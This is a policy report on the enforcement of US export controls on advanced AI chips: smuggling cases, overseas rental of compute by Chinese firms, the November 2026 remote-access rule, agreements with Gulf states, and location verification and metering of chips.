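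The gap could also have innocent causes. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going. If a server were built in Malaysia and sold to China through Hong Kong, China would record an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia would record an export to Hong Kong. Companies legally build many servers in Malaysia. TrendForce (2025) reported that Supermicro's new plant in the state of Johor could produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn also has a plant there. Many servers contain no restricted chips, and until April 2025 some could legally have contained H20s. Importing countries generally also include freight and insurance in the value of goods, but this adds far too little to explain a sixfold difference.

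Smuggling would produce the same pattern, though, because a smuggler has to deceive only Malaysian customs, which might stop a shipment of AI servers. Chinese customs has no American rule to enforce. In October 2026, Malaysian customs found 30 AI servers declared as ordinary electronic goods, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. If they had got through, they would have been missing from Malaysia's server exports but could have appeared in China's server imports. The trade gap makes a large flow through Malaysia more believable, but it can't show how large it is, because nobody knows how much of the gap comes from legal trade.

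### What the enforcers can do

BIS had a 2025 budget of $191 million to write and enforce controls on all goods, and the White House asked Congress for $313 million for the following year. CNAS put the part available for enforcement at $55 million. It estimated that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from just three of the cases reported in newspapers. CNAS argues that more staff and better tools would pay for themselves, since the fine in a single large case could exceed BIS's entire budget.

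In the 1990s officials inspected only about a quarter of the supercomputers they were supposed to visit. Inspections can also fail when they do take place. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up thousands of non-working copies of servers to fool the manufacturer's auditors in August 2025, and reused some of them when the Commerce Department came to inspect. In Scannell's account of the indictment, one auditor was being entertained at the intermediary's expense when he should have been checking the warehouse. An inspector could expose a dummy by asking to see the server run, but that takes time and technical skill, and the owner has to have the machine installed and powered. Inspections would matter less if chips had a built-in way to verify their location.

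In December 2025, according to the indictment, Sun helped prepare the dummy servers used to deceive the Commerce Department. Prosecutors brought charges three months later and had surveillance footage of the preparations. By then the real servers had allegedly gone to China, and the US has no practical way to get them back.

The Commerce and Justice Departments say 17 people have been charged in six investigations under the Trump administration, Business Today reports. They published the count while defending themselves against criticism of the Megaspeed inquiry. Some cases moved faster than others. Police arrested Hsu in May 2025, about seven months after his scheme began, while the Supermicro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, nearly two and a half years before the indictment.

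The government already suspected Megaspeed in 2024 but did not add it to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. BIS had inspected the company 17 months before the listing, so a lack of staff cannot explain the whole delay. According to Stanciuc's *US blacklists Megaspeed, the chip firm* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted the listing for months but that "commerce has the pen". A larger budget would not shorten this kind of delay. Other companies waited too, as the Commerce Department had added no new organisations to the list since October 2025, according to the Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

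The delay may have done limited harm, since Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. But Nvidia did so voluntarily, and Megaspeed seems to have had at least one other supplier. Experts disagree about what the listing adds. McGuire, a former US official, points out that BIS left out a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made goods, and Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. But according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, so officials will now normally refuse any licence for Megaspeed to buy them.

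### Singapore and Malaysia

The US also depends on police and customs officers in the countries the chips pass through, whose laws have different aims. Singapore does not enforce unilateral US export controls, but it prosecutes people who lie to suppliers about who will use the servers, because that is fraud under Singaporean law. In February 2025 it charged three men in a case that prosecutors later valued at $390 million. In total, it has charged four people and four companies in such cases, according to Outlook India. It is also investigating whether Megaspeed broke local laws.

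In November 2026, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said that the American company Supermicro had cooperated only to a limited extent with its inquiry into false declarations, a claim the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said the US had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, Fortune (2025) reported. Malaysia later imposed export controls on American AI chips at Washington's request, which gave its customs officers legal grounds to stop shipments. They seized 72 servers in June 2026 and the 30 misdeclared ones in October, and they link a single network to at least five cases together worth over $25 million. That sum is less than 1% of the gap in the 2024–25 trade figures. Malaysia may be catching only a small share of the traffic, or smugglers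 may have moved elsewhere after the controls began.

On 19 November 2026 the US began requiring exporters to get a licence before sending high-end AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company or its subsidiary. This could stop some intermediaries before they receive any servers, if the officials reviewing applications can tell a real cloud company from a front.

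## Can chips in third countries be kept from restricted users?

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could usually rent Nvidia's best chips in Malaysia legally instead of smuggling them, and cloud companies had no general duty to tell the US government about it. Available estimates suggest that Chinese firms get at least as much computing power through remote access as from smuggled chips.

### Why the export rules missed rental

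Export rules apply to goods, software and technical information that one party sends to another. An engineer in Shanghai who rents servers in Malaysia sends data over the internet and gets back a trained model, while the chips stay in Malaysia. BIS had advised that its rules did not cover such a service because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, calls this guidance widely cited.

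The data centre first had to import the chips, and BIS did regulate that step. But exporters needed a licence only if the chips were going to one of about 40 countries, or if the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Legal 500, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026). A Malaysian company could therefore buy chips for a Malaysian data centre without a licence, whoever its customers were.

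The October 2023 rule covered exports "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, which could be read to include chips bought for a Chinese tenant. But the rule did not mention rental, and companies took renting to be legal. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips as new data centres there sold computing power to China.

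Chinese firms could also rent chips inside the United States. BIS had even less control over that, because selling a chip to a company in the US is not an export. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, thinks Chinese firms mostly chose other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily inside the US.

### What Chinese firms rent

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. In December the Chinese technology company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips, according to Tan.

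ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was working on a larger plan with a Malaysian company, Aolani Cloud, to install about 36,000 Blackwell chips at a cost of more than $2.5 billion, the Wall Street Journal reported. Aolani would own and run the machines, although its existing hardware was worth only about $100 million, according to the summary by Particle.news. Both Aolani and Nvidia said the arrangement complied with US rules.

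Tan argues that any one rental may be less alarming than the total, since INF Tech had enough chips to adjust a leading model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. "Orders of magnitude" seems too strong. If a Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100e, INF Tech had about 5,800 H100e. At 40% of peak speed on 8-bit numbers, those chips would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, a third of the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Training the newest models probably took far more computation, but ByteDance's planned cluster would have about 16 times INF Tech's capacity.

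No cloud company publishes how much computing power its Chinese customers rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates the total at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. To get the upper figure, King started with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted chips sold to China, chips sold to companies without a cloud business, and chips set aside for leading American AI laboratories. After further adjustments, about 9 million H100e remained, so the upper figure would be right only if Chinese firms had rented all of them. King based the lower figure on reported rentals and thinks the true number is probably close to it.

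ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a median estimate of 1.03 million H100e, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. ChinaTalk assigned each known overseas project a range of possible sizes, added an allowance for undiscovered projects and repeatedly drew random values. The biggest uncertainty was the size of a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses with the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would say.

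Both estimates draw on press reports of the same few projects, so they are not independent. But even their low figures roughly match Epoch AI's central estimate for all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025. ChinaTalk estimates that remote access supplies over a third of the 2.8 million H100e available to Chinese companies, adding nearly 60% to what they have at home. King cites the same estimate of rentals but gives the increase as at least 80%, which implies a smaller stock at home.

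ChinaTalk also estimated how much compute China would need to train and run its models, and again arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. The second author admits to a lot of guessing and says both totals could be wrong. The match is also weak evidence about rental in particular, since a larger domestic stock with less rental would give the same total.

Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese firms can use the rented chips for large training runs, arguing that signals take too long to travel between China and the data centres. This objection is weak because the chips in a training run need to exchange results quickly with each other, which they can do inside one building in Johor wherever the engineers are.

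### Earlier attempts to close the gap

In January 2024 BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. This would have given officials some of the information that King and ChinaTalk had to guess at, but it would not have banned rental. The requirements applied to American providers and their resellers, so an Indonesian company renting out its own chips would have had no duty to report. BIS did not adopt the proposal, and ChinaTalk was still urging the government to do so two years later.

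The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further, by limiting how many chips most countries could import. It sorted the world into three tiers:

- Eighteen close partners in the first tier faced few restrictions.
- Most other countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, were in the second tier. Each could import chips with a combined TPP of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025). A country that aligned its own export controls with those of the US could get up to twice as much.
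- China and other arms-embargoed countries were in the third tier, where the existing bans continued.

ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, about 90,000 H100e, would have used nearly twice the country's basic allowance. But cloud companies approved by the US government could build in second-tier countries without counting towards the national limit, if they met conditions on security and on how much of their computing power they placed in each region. Small orders, up to a TPP of 26.9 million or about 1,700 advanced chips, needed no licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

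SemiAnalysis thought the rule would make it much harder to re-export chips illegally and might also restrict Chinese access through the cloud, though with a big loophole. It also believed the rule deliberately gave Google, Microsoft and Amazon an advantage over foreign providers. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, so nobody found out whether the national limits would have worked.

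At the same time, BIS warned exporters to be suspicious if a data centre trained models for Chinese companies. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, such training could be a sign of prohibited work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, and BIS could put a foreign company that supported it on the Entity List. Ordinary commercial training was not banned. In May 2026 BIS issued a statement on Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries, which had needed a licence to receive advanced chips since 2023. The statement did not settle whether a company with no Chinese owner could import the chips and rent them to a Chinese customer.

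A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have let BIS treat some remote use of a controlled chip as an export, whether the chip was in Malaysia or in Virginia. The House of Representatives passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, then passed a revised one by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Only the House had voted when Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* stated in its title that Congress had closed the loophole, and the bill had still not become law in November. Even if it had, BIS would have needed to write rules before anything changed for cloud customers.

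### The rule of November 2026

BIS then acted without the new law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule and directed BIS to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). WilmerHale took this unusual statement as a sign that the government had been divided over the rule.

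The US now requires a licence to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre abroad that gives restricted companies computing power with an "aggregate TPP" of more than 12 million. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials decide each application on its merits, with no presumption of refusal.

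The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites connected so that they share resources and work as a whole. An operator therefore cannot put 500 H100s in each of two connected buildings and count the buildings separately. The rule also covers indirect access, such as when a Singaporean company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese client.

The control still applies after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Thailand replaces a Japanese customer with a Chinese one and exceeds the limit as a result, the operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved. BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, which US export law already regulates. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the requirement applies to whoever holds the chips, including an operator that had no part in the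 original purchase.

Data centres that already supplied restricted companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they face "future export restrictions", which could be a serious threat to a company that needs new chips every few years. Tan reports that much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia was due to serve Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years, so the deadline affects existing business as well as future plans. Legal 500 notes that the rule leaves open what happens to an operator that has applied but has no licence when the 90 days end.

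Computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system" is exempt if the exporter reports it to BIS. Such systems choose which products or videos to show a user, and ByteDance and other Chinese internet companies rely on them. The exemption does not cover systems that generate new content, so a customer would break the conditions if it used the chips for recommendations during the day and trained a chatbot on them at night. The exporter would have trouble noticing, because cloud companies say they generally do not monitor what their customers run.

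The same rule contains the new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts American companies from this requirement but not from the limit on rental, so Oracle could import chips into Malaysia without the country licence but would still need permission to rent a large cluster to ByteDance. Exporters using the exemption must report each month who received which chips, how many and where, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The reports should give BIS a record of shipments to these countries, which it has so far lacked.

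### What 12 million TPP allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

These chips would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days if they ran at 40% of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. On 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast, the total would be about 4.7 × 10²⁴. Even at the higher speed, a customer would need more than five years to reach President Biden's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The limit is only about 300 for Blackwell chips.

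The known rentals are well above it:

| Chinese customer | Location | Blackwell chips | Approximate H100e | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Indonesia | 2,300 | 5,800 | About 8 |
| Tencent | Japan | 15,000 | 37,500 | About 50 |
| ByteDance (planned) | Malaysia | 36,000 | 90,000 | Over 100 |

The Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders was more than twice as high as the new limit, although it applied to exports rather than rentals. The new limit would interfere with any serious attempt to train a leading general-purpose model at one site, but it would do little to prevent the training of smaller specialised models. AlphaFold 2, for example, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, which chips rented up to the limit could perform in less than four days.

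The limit applies to capacity, not to how long a customer can use it. It also does not stop a Chinese company from renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators. Those chips would be of little use for one large training run because they could not exchange results quickly enough, and if the operators connected their sites to fix this, the sites could count as linked. But the company could still run separate experiments at each site. Spreading the work is also an obvious way to run finished models, such as chatbots, within the rule, because they need far less communication between sites.

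It may also be unclear whether the limit applies to each restricted company or to all of them together. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes it as the amount supplied to a single restricted company, while WilmerHale and Legal 500 refer to companies in the plural. If BIS adds the amounts together, two Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would put a data centre over the limit.

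### Who has to know the customer

The rule leaves most of the checking to companies, starting with the exporter, and no inspector counts the computing power that Chinese customers use. The exporter must get enough information from the data centre to tell whether restricted companies own or control any of its customers, and must keep the records. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use. The exporter must also tell the buyer that a later change of customers could require a licence.

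Under most export rules, a seller is liable only for what it knows or has reason to know, so a seller that asks few questions is hard to prosecute. The presumption removes the advantage of not asking, and a data centre that keeps its customers' names secret may be unable to buy the chips at all. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the exporter has to consider who controls a customer as well as who owns it.

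Still, the exporter has only the information the data centre provides, and the data centre often has only what its customer provides. Tan lists several ways to mislead them, including using anonymous shell companies, hiding the user's location with software and splitting a training run among several clusters. BIS has few people to check this information, as the failed inspections in the smuggling cases suggest. A second source of information would help. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could compare those figures with exporters' monthly reports, though neither would identify the remote user.

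Rental has one large advantage for enforcers over smuggling, which is that an operator can cut off a cloud customer in minutes. If BIS discovers a violation, it can pressure the operator, which wants more American chips, to end it.

BIS's legal power to do this is less certain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to regulate rental. A data centre challenging the rule could cite that support against BIS. BIS's authority is probably weakest over a foreign operator that imported its chips legally and has only changed customers.

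BIS also claims that some past rentals were illegal. It says the words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule already covered chips exported to a data centre where a Chinese company was the only remote user or used more than half of the computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. If BIS is right, some of the largest clusters built for Chinese tenants may have been unlawful even though the companies involved thought they were legal. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past arrangements contestable, and *BIS Buys a New Toaster* ridicules them as a control that nobody could see.

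Some objections to restricting rental are strategic. American agencies can legally obtain information about foreign customers from American cloud companies, so letting Chinese developers rent from them might reveal what the developers are working on. Tan notes that the US could also have kept a ban in reserve until Chinese AI became more threatening. Supporters of controls reply that it makes no sense to forbid Nvidia to sell a chip to a Chinese company while letting a data centre rent the same chip to that company. By King's and ChinaTalk's estimates, the rentals are too large to be a minor exception, which strengthens the supporters' case. The intelligence argument is strongest for data centres in the US, which the new rule probably does not cover. If Chinese firms move their training there, American agencies may learn more about it, but the rule will have reduced China's computing power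 less than intended.

The rule is too new to judge. The first real evidence should come after 17 February 2027, when operators will have had to get licences, drop customers or risk continuing without permission.

### The bargain with the Gulf states

The US has dealt with the United Arab Emirates differently, offering access to chips in return for promises about China. Its main partner there is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the Emirati national security adviser. US officials worried that G42's ties to Chinese companies, including Huawei, could give China access to American technology. In December 2023 G42's chief executive said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides.

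In April 2024, Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed an assurance agreement on security and compliance with export rules, which Microsoft described as binding and written in close consultation with both governments. In November 2025, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. At 2.5 H100e per chip, each company's allowance is almost 90,000 H100e, about the size of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia.

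These announcements show what the companies promised, but not whether they kept their promises. Neither Microsoft nor the Commerce Department was an independent inspector. Microsoft could look inside G42's operations, but it had also invested in the company and wanted to sell cloud services in the region. The Commerce Department had more leverage because it could refuse further licences. Its approval suggests that officials were satisfied, though the Trump administration also wanted to promote exports of American AI.

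The removal of Huawei equipment is also the easier of the two main promises to check, because an inspector can walk through a data centre and see whether the equipment has gone. To check whether Chinese companies are using the remaining machines, the inspector needs to review customer records for as long as the chips are in use. When India bought its Cray supercomputer in the 1980s, the US could directly supervise that one machine for years. A cluster of 35,000 chips with many remote customers is much harder to supervise.

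The UAE has since received better terms. Most exports of advanced chips to the country still need a licence, but since July 2026 officials have reviewed applications with a presumption of approval, and exports to certain listed organisations need no licence if every end user is also on the list. The November 2026 rule kept this arrangement. However, Legal 500 notes that favoured status does not override the new control on data centres. An Emirati operator that can import the chips freely will still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, and the US will depend on that operator's customer checks to know when a licence is required.

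## Can a chip enforce a rule about its own use or location?

Customer checks depend on what companies choose to disclose, so some researchers and lawmakers want to build part of the control into the chip. The chip could report its location or block forbidden jobs. Nvidia once tried blocking jobs this way on a mass-market product, for commercial reasons.

### The mining limiter of 2021

In early 2021 gamers struggled to buy graphics cards because so many people were using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Mining meant repeating one kind of calculation for a chance to earn new coins. That February Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter designed to detect this calculation and roughly halve its speed, while games ran normally. Nvidia hoped miners would buy a separate line of cards instead.

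Within three weeks, Nvidia accidentally released software that lifted the limiter on some machines. It put a revised version into new cards from May 2021. By August, independent programmers were getting about 70% of full mining speed from those cards, and in May 2022 they reached almost full speed. The revised limiter had worked as designed for about three months and partly for about nine more. Ethereum abolished mining in September 2022.

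Nvidia's limit was hard to enforce. Millions of anonymous owners had physical access to the cards and could make money by removing the limit, and one published program could help all of them. Data-centre chips have far fewer owners, who usually want updates and more chips from Nvidia. But each chip is worth tens of thousands of dollars, and a smuggler's customer may have a government's backing.

The episode is a good reason not to rely on a chip to recognise and block a forbidden calculation when its owner is free to tamper with it. It is weaker evidence against location checks, which only require the chip to respond to a query. Nvidia could not tell a card with a bypassed limiter from any other, but if a chip stops responding to location checks, officials have a reason to investigate, as long as someone keeps a list of the chips that should respond.

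### Working out distance from delay

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, found timed signals the most promising way to check a chip's location. Satellite positioning, an alternative listed in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, would need a receiver in the chip and a signal inside the building.

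In a timed check, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply reaches a server within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, because the signal cannot travel faster than the speed of light (300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2). If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be on Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, which is more than 1,800 km away. A server in Hanoi, less than 150 km from the Chinese border, would need a reply in under a millisecond to show that the chip is not in China.

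Real networks are slower than this limit. Light in a glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its full speed, cables take detours, and routers and the chip itself need time to respond. If a chip is 300 km from the server, the round trip through fibre takes 3 milliseconds. If detours and processing add another 7, the test shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km. A slow reply therefore doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be causing the delay. Congestion changes from minute to minute, and *AI Compute Governance*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, warns that a fixed allowance for it produces false alarms. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply helps, as does using a closer server.

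With a dozen or more servers and knowledge of typical network speeds, an operator can estimate a chip's position instead of only limiting where it could be. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports such checks, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (100 km), enough to identify the country nearly every time. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) relays a less favourable description, in which the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best and cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart. The method also cannot show who is using a chip, so it cannot help enforce the November 2026 limit on rentals.

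Location verification is cheap. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmark servers would give good accuracy worldwide. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) estimate that adapting the chips' built-in software would cost under $1 million and running the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

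The speed of light limits how far away the answering device can be, but that device may not be the chip. If someone copied a chip's secret key to another machine near the server, that machine could answer while the chip ran in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by small physical differences between them instead of by keys. They re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests. Avellar and Grunewald write that an adversary could also take over a landmark server or use unusually fast links to make a chip look closer than it is. Fast links can distort an estimate based on typical network speeds, but not a limit based on the speed of light.

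### What Nvidia has deployed

Nvidia's location software, Fleet Intelligence, began as an optional tool. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* described it in December 2025, and it became generally available in May 2026. Data-centre operators install a program on their servers that reports temperatures, power use, faults and similar data to Nvidia's cloud service. According to Nvidia, the program cannot change the servers' settings, and customers can inspect its source code. On Nvidia's Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, the program also has each chip sign a record of its configuration, which Nvidia checks daily. The older H100 and H200 get the monitoring without the signatures, which leaves a gap because many smuggled chips are older than Blackwell.

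Nvidia's introduction to the tool explains the signatures in detail but not how the tool determines a chip's location. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) cites a December 2025 Reuters report that the time a chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers could reveal which country it is in. Avellar and Grunewald also describe a timed check from Nvidia, which they say is under development. Separately, researchers have demonstrated a rudimentary version on H100s.

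Nvidia is gradually requiring more companies to use the tool. In early November 2026 it began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that participation was still voluntary elsewhere, and that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for all "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the US. It gave no start date, list of chips or penalty for refusing.

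Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips. That is less than 2% of the 5.9 million chips Epoch AI expects the company to make in 2026 alone, and the operators who enrolled voluntarily probably had the least to hide. A smuggler can leave the program off. The tool becomes useful for enforcement when someone compares its reports with sales records. If a company bought 10,000 chips and only 7,000 appear in the reports, an inspector knows which 3,000 to ask about, though some may be in storage or switched off.

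At least one seller seems willing to accept the burden of using Nvidia's fleet intelligence tool. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for chips (*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026).

### The Chip Security Act

The US government also tried to make location checks a condition of export through the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, the rule offered some foreign data centres easier access to chips if they could show that the chips had stayed in the declared country, and it named timed checks as one way to show this.

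The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the original bill as requiring a "chip security mechanism" in controlled AI chips before export, and requiring exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, a week after the Supermicro indictment. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

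The Act might not put anything new into a chip. Its March text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), counts periodic on-site audits as a security mechanism. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and have up to a year after the Act became law to require it. The Commerce Secretary could also waive some rules to protect American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case suggest this is a real danger.

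In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Seventeen days later Nvidia announced its requirement for neoclouds, which makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible for customers who cooperate.

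### Backdoors and trust

In August 2025, Nvidia publicly objected that a hidden way into a chip would also help hackers and hostile governments, and that foreign customers would lose trust in American technology. Its slogan was "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 chip, citing American proposals for tracking chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

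Supporters reply that the bill does not require such features. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that says the Act does not require any mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would limit what a chip can do outside a permitted area.) A timed check needs only a signed reply. Nvidia's decision to publish its monitoring program's code also lets customers look for hidden functions.

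This answers the objection to the present bill better than the worry about later proposals. Foster plans to propose that advanced chips need a licence to operate, which a system would verify before a chip could connect. That would come close to the kill switch that Nvidia warned about. Even without a kill switch, attackers could look for flaws in any software that handles messages from outside. Chinese buyers who distrust the US government may also not care that the check is harmless, so it could reduce trust even if the security complaint is weak.

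### Checks that could be ready within a year

Avellar and Grunewald looked for ways to verify compliance that governments and companies could introduce in about a year. They found ten, and only the timed check depends on a feature of the chip. They rated the six location checks as follows:

| Location check | Maturity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low |
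| On-site inspection | Established | High |
| Fixed video cameras | Relatively established | Medium |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium |
| Random requests to return a chip | Novel | High |
| Timed signals | Novel | High |

"Novel" means that nobody yet uses the method to verify export controls, so its "high" rating is a judgement about how well it should work. Video is cheaper than travel, but an owner could use AI to fake the footage. The auditor would therefore have to ask staff for unscripted actions, such as holding up a code.

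With random return requests, BIS would pick chips by serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or trade office. Small samples can reveal large diversions. If a company had secretly sold 10% of its chips, a random sample of 30 would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of including none of the missing ones. The disruption would be small, since data centres already replace failed chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its A100s and H100s a year. BIS would first need staff who could spot a swapped serial number and a register of chips and their owners, which it does not have.

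Timed checks and physical inspections work better together. A dummy server with a genuine-looking label may fool an inspector, but it cannot produce a working chip's signed reply. Georgetown University researchers Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen found timed checks more cost-effective than inspections and recommended combining the checks with a few inspections.

### Measuring what a chip does

Enforcing rules on AI training would also require someone to know what the chips are calculating. Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. A mechanism can be rated "currently deployable" when only a working prototype exists, so the rating does not mean that the mechanism is in use.

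Cloud companies' billing records, which are already in use, show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but not what happens on privately owned chips or across several providers. Software that recognises AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signs has reached 95% accuracy in tests on ten types of model. Ansari rates it as deployable where the customer cooperates, but notes that nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work, a problem Nvidia's limiter also faced.

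A meter inside the chip would avoid guessing at the purpose of a calculation by counting every operation. Designers have proposed three versions:

- The chip could contain thousands of small security blocks that let it run only while it has a paid-up or licensed allowance. Ten thousand blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors.
- A separate processor in a tamper-proof case could monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. This is easier to protect physically, but nobody knows how much it would slow the chip down.
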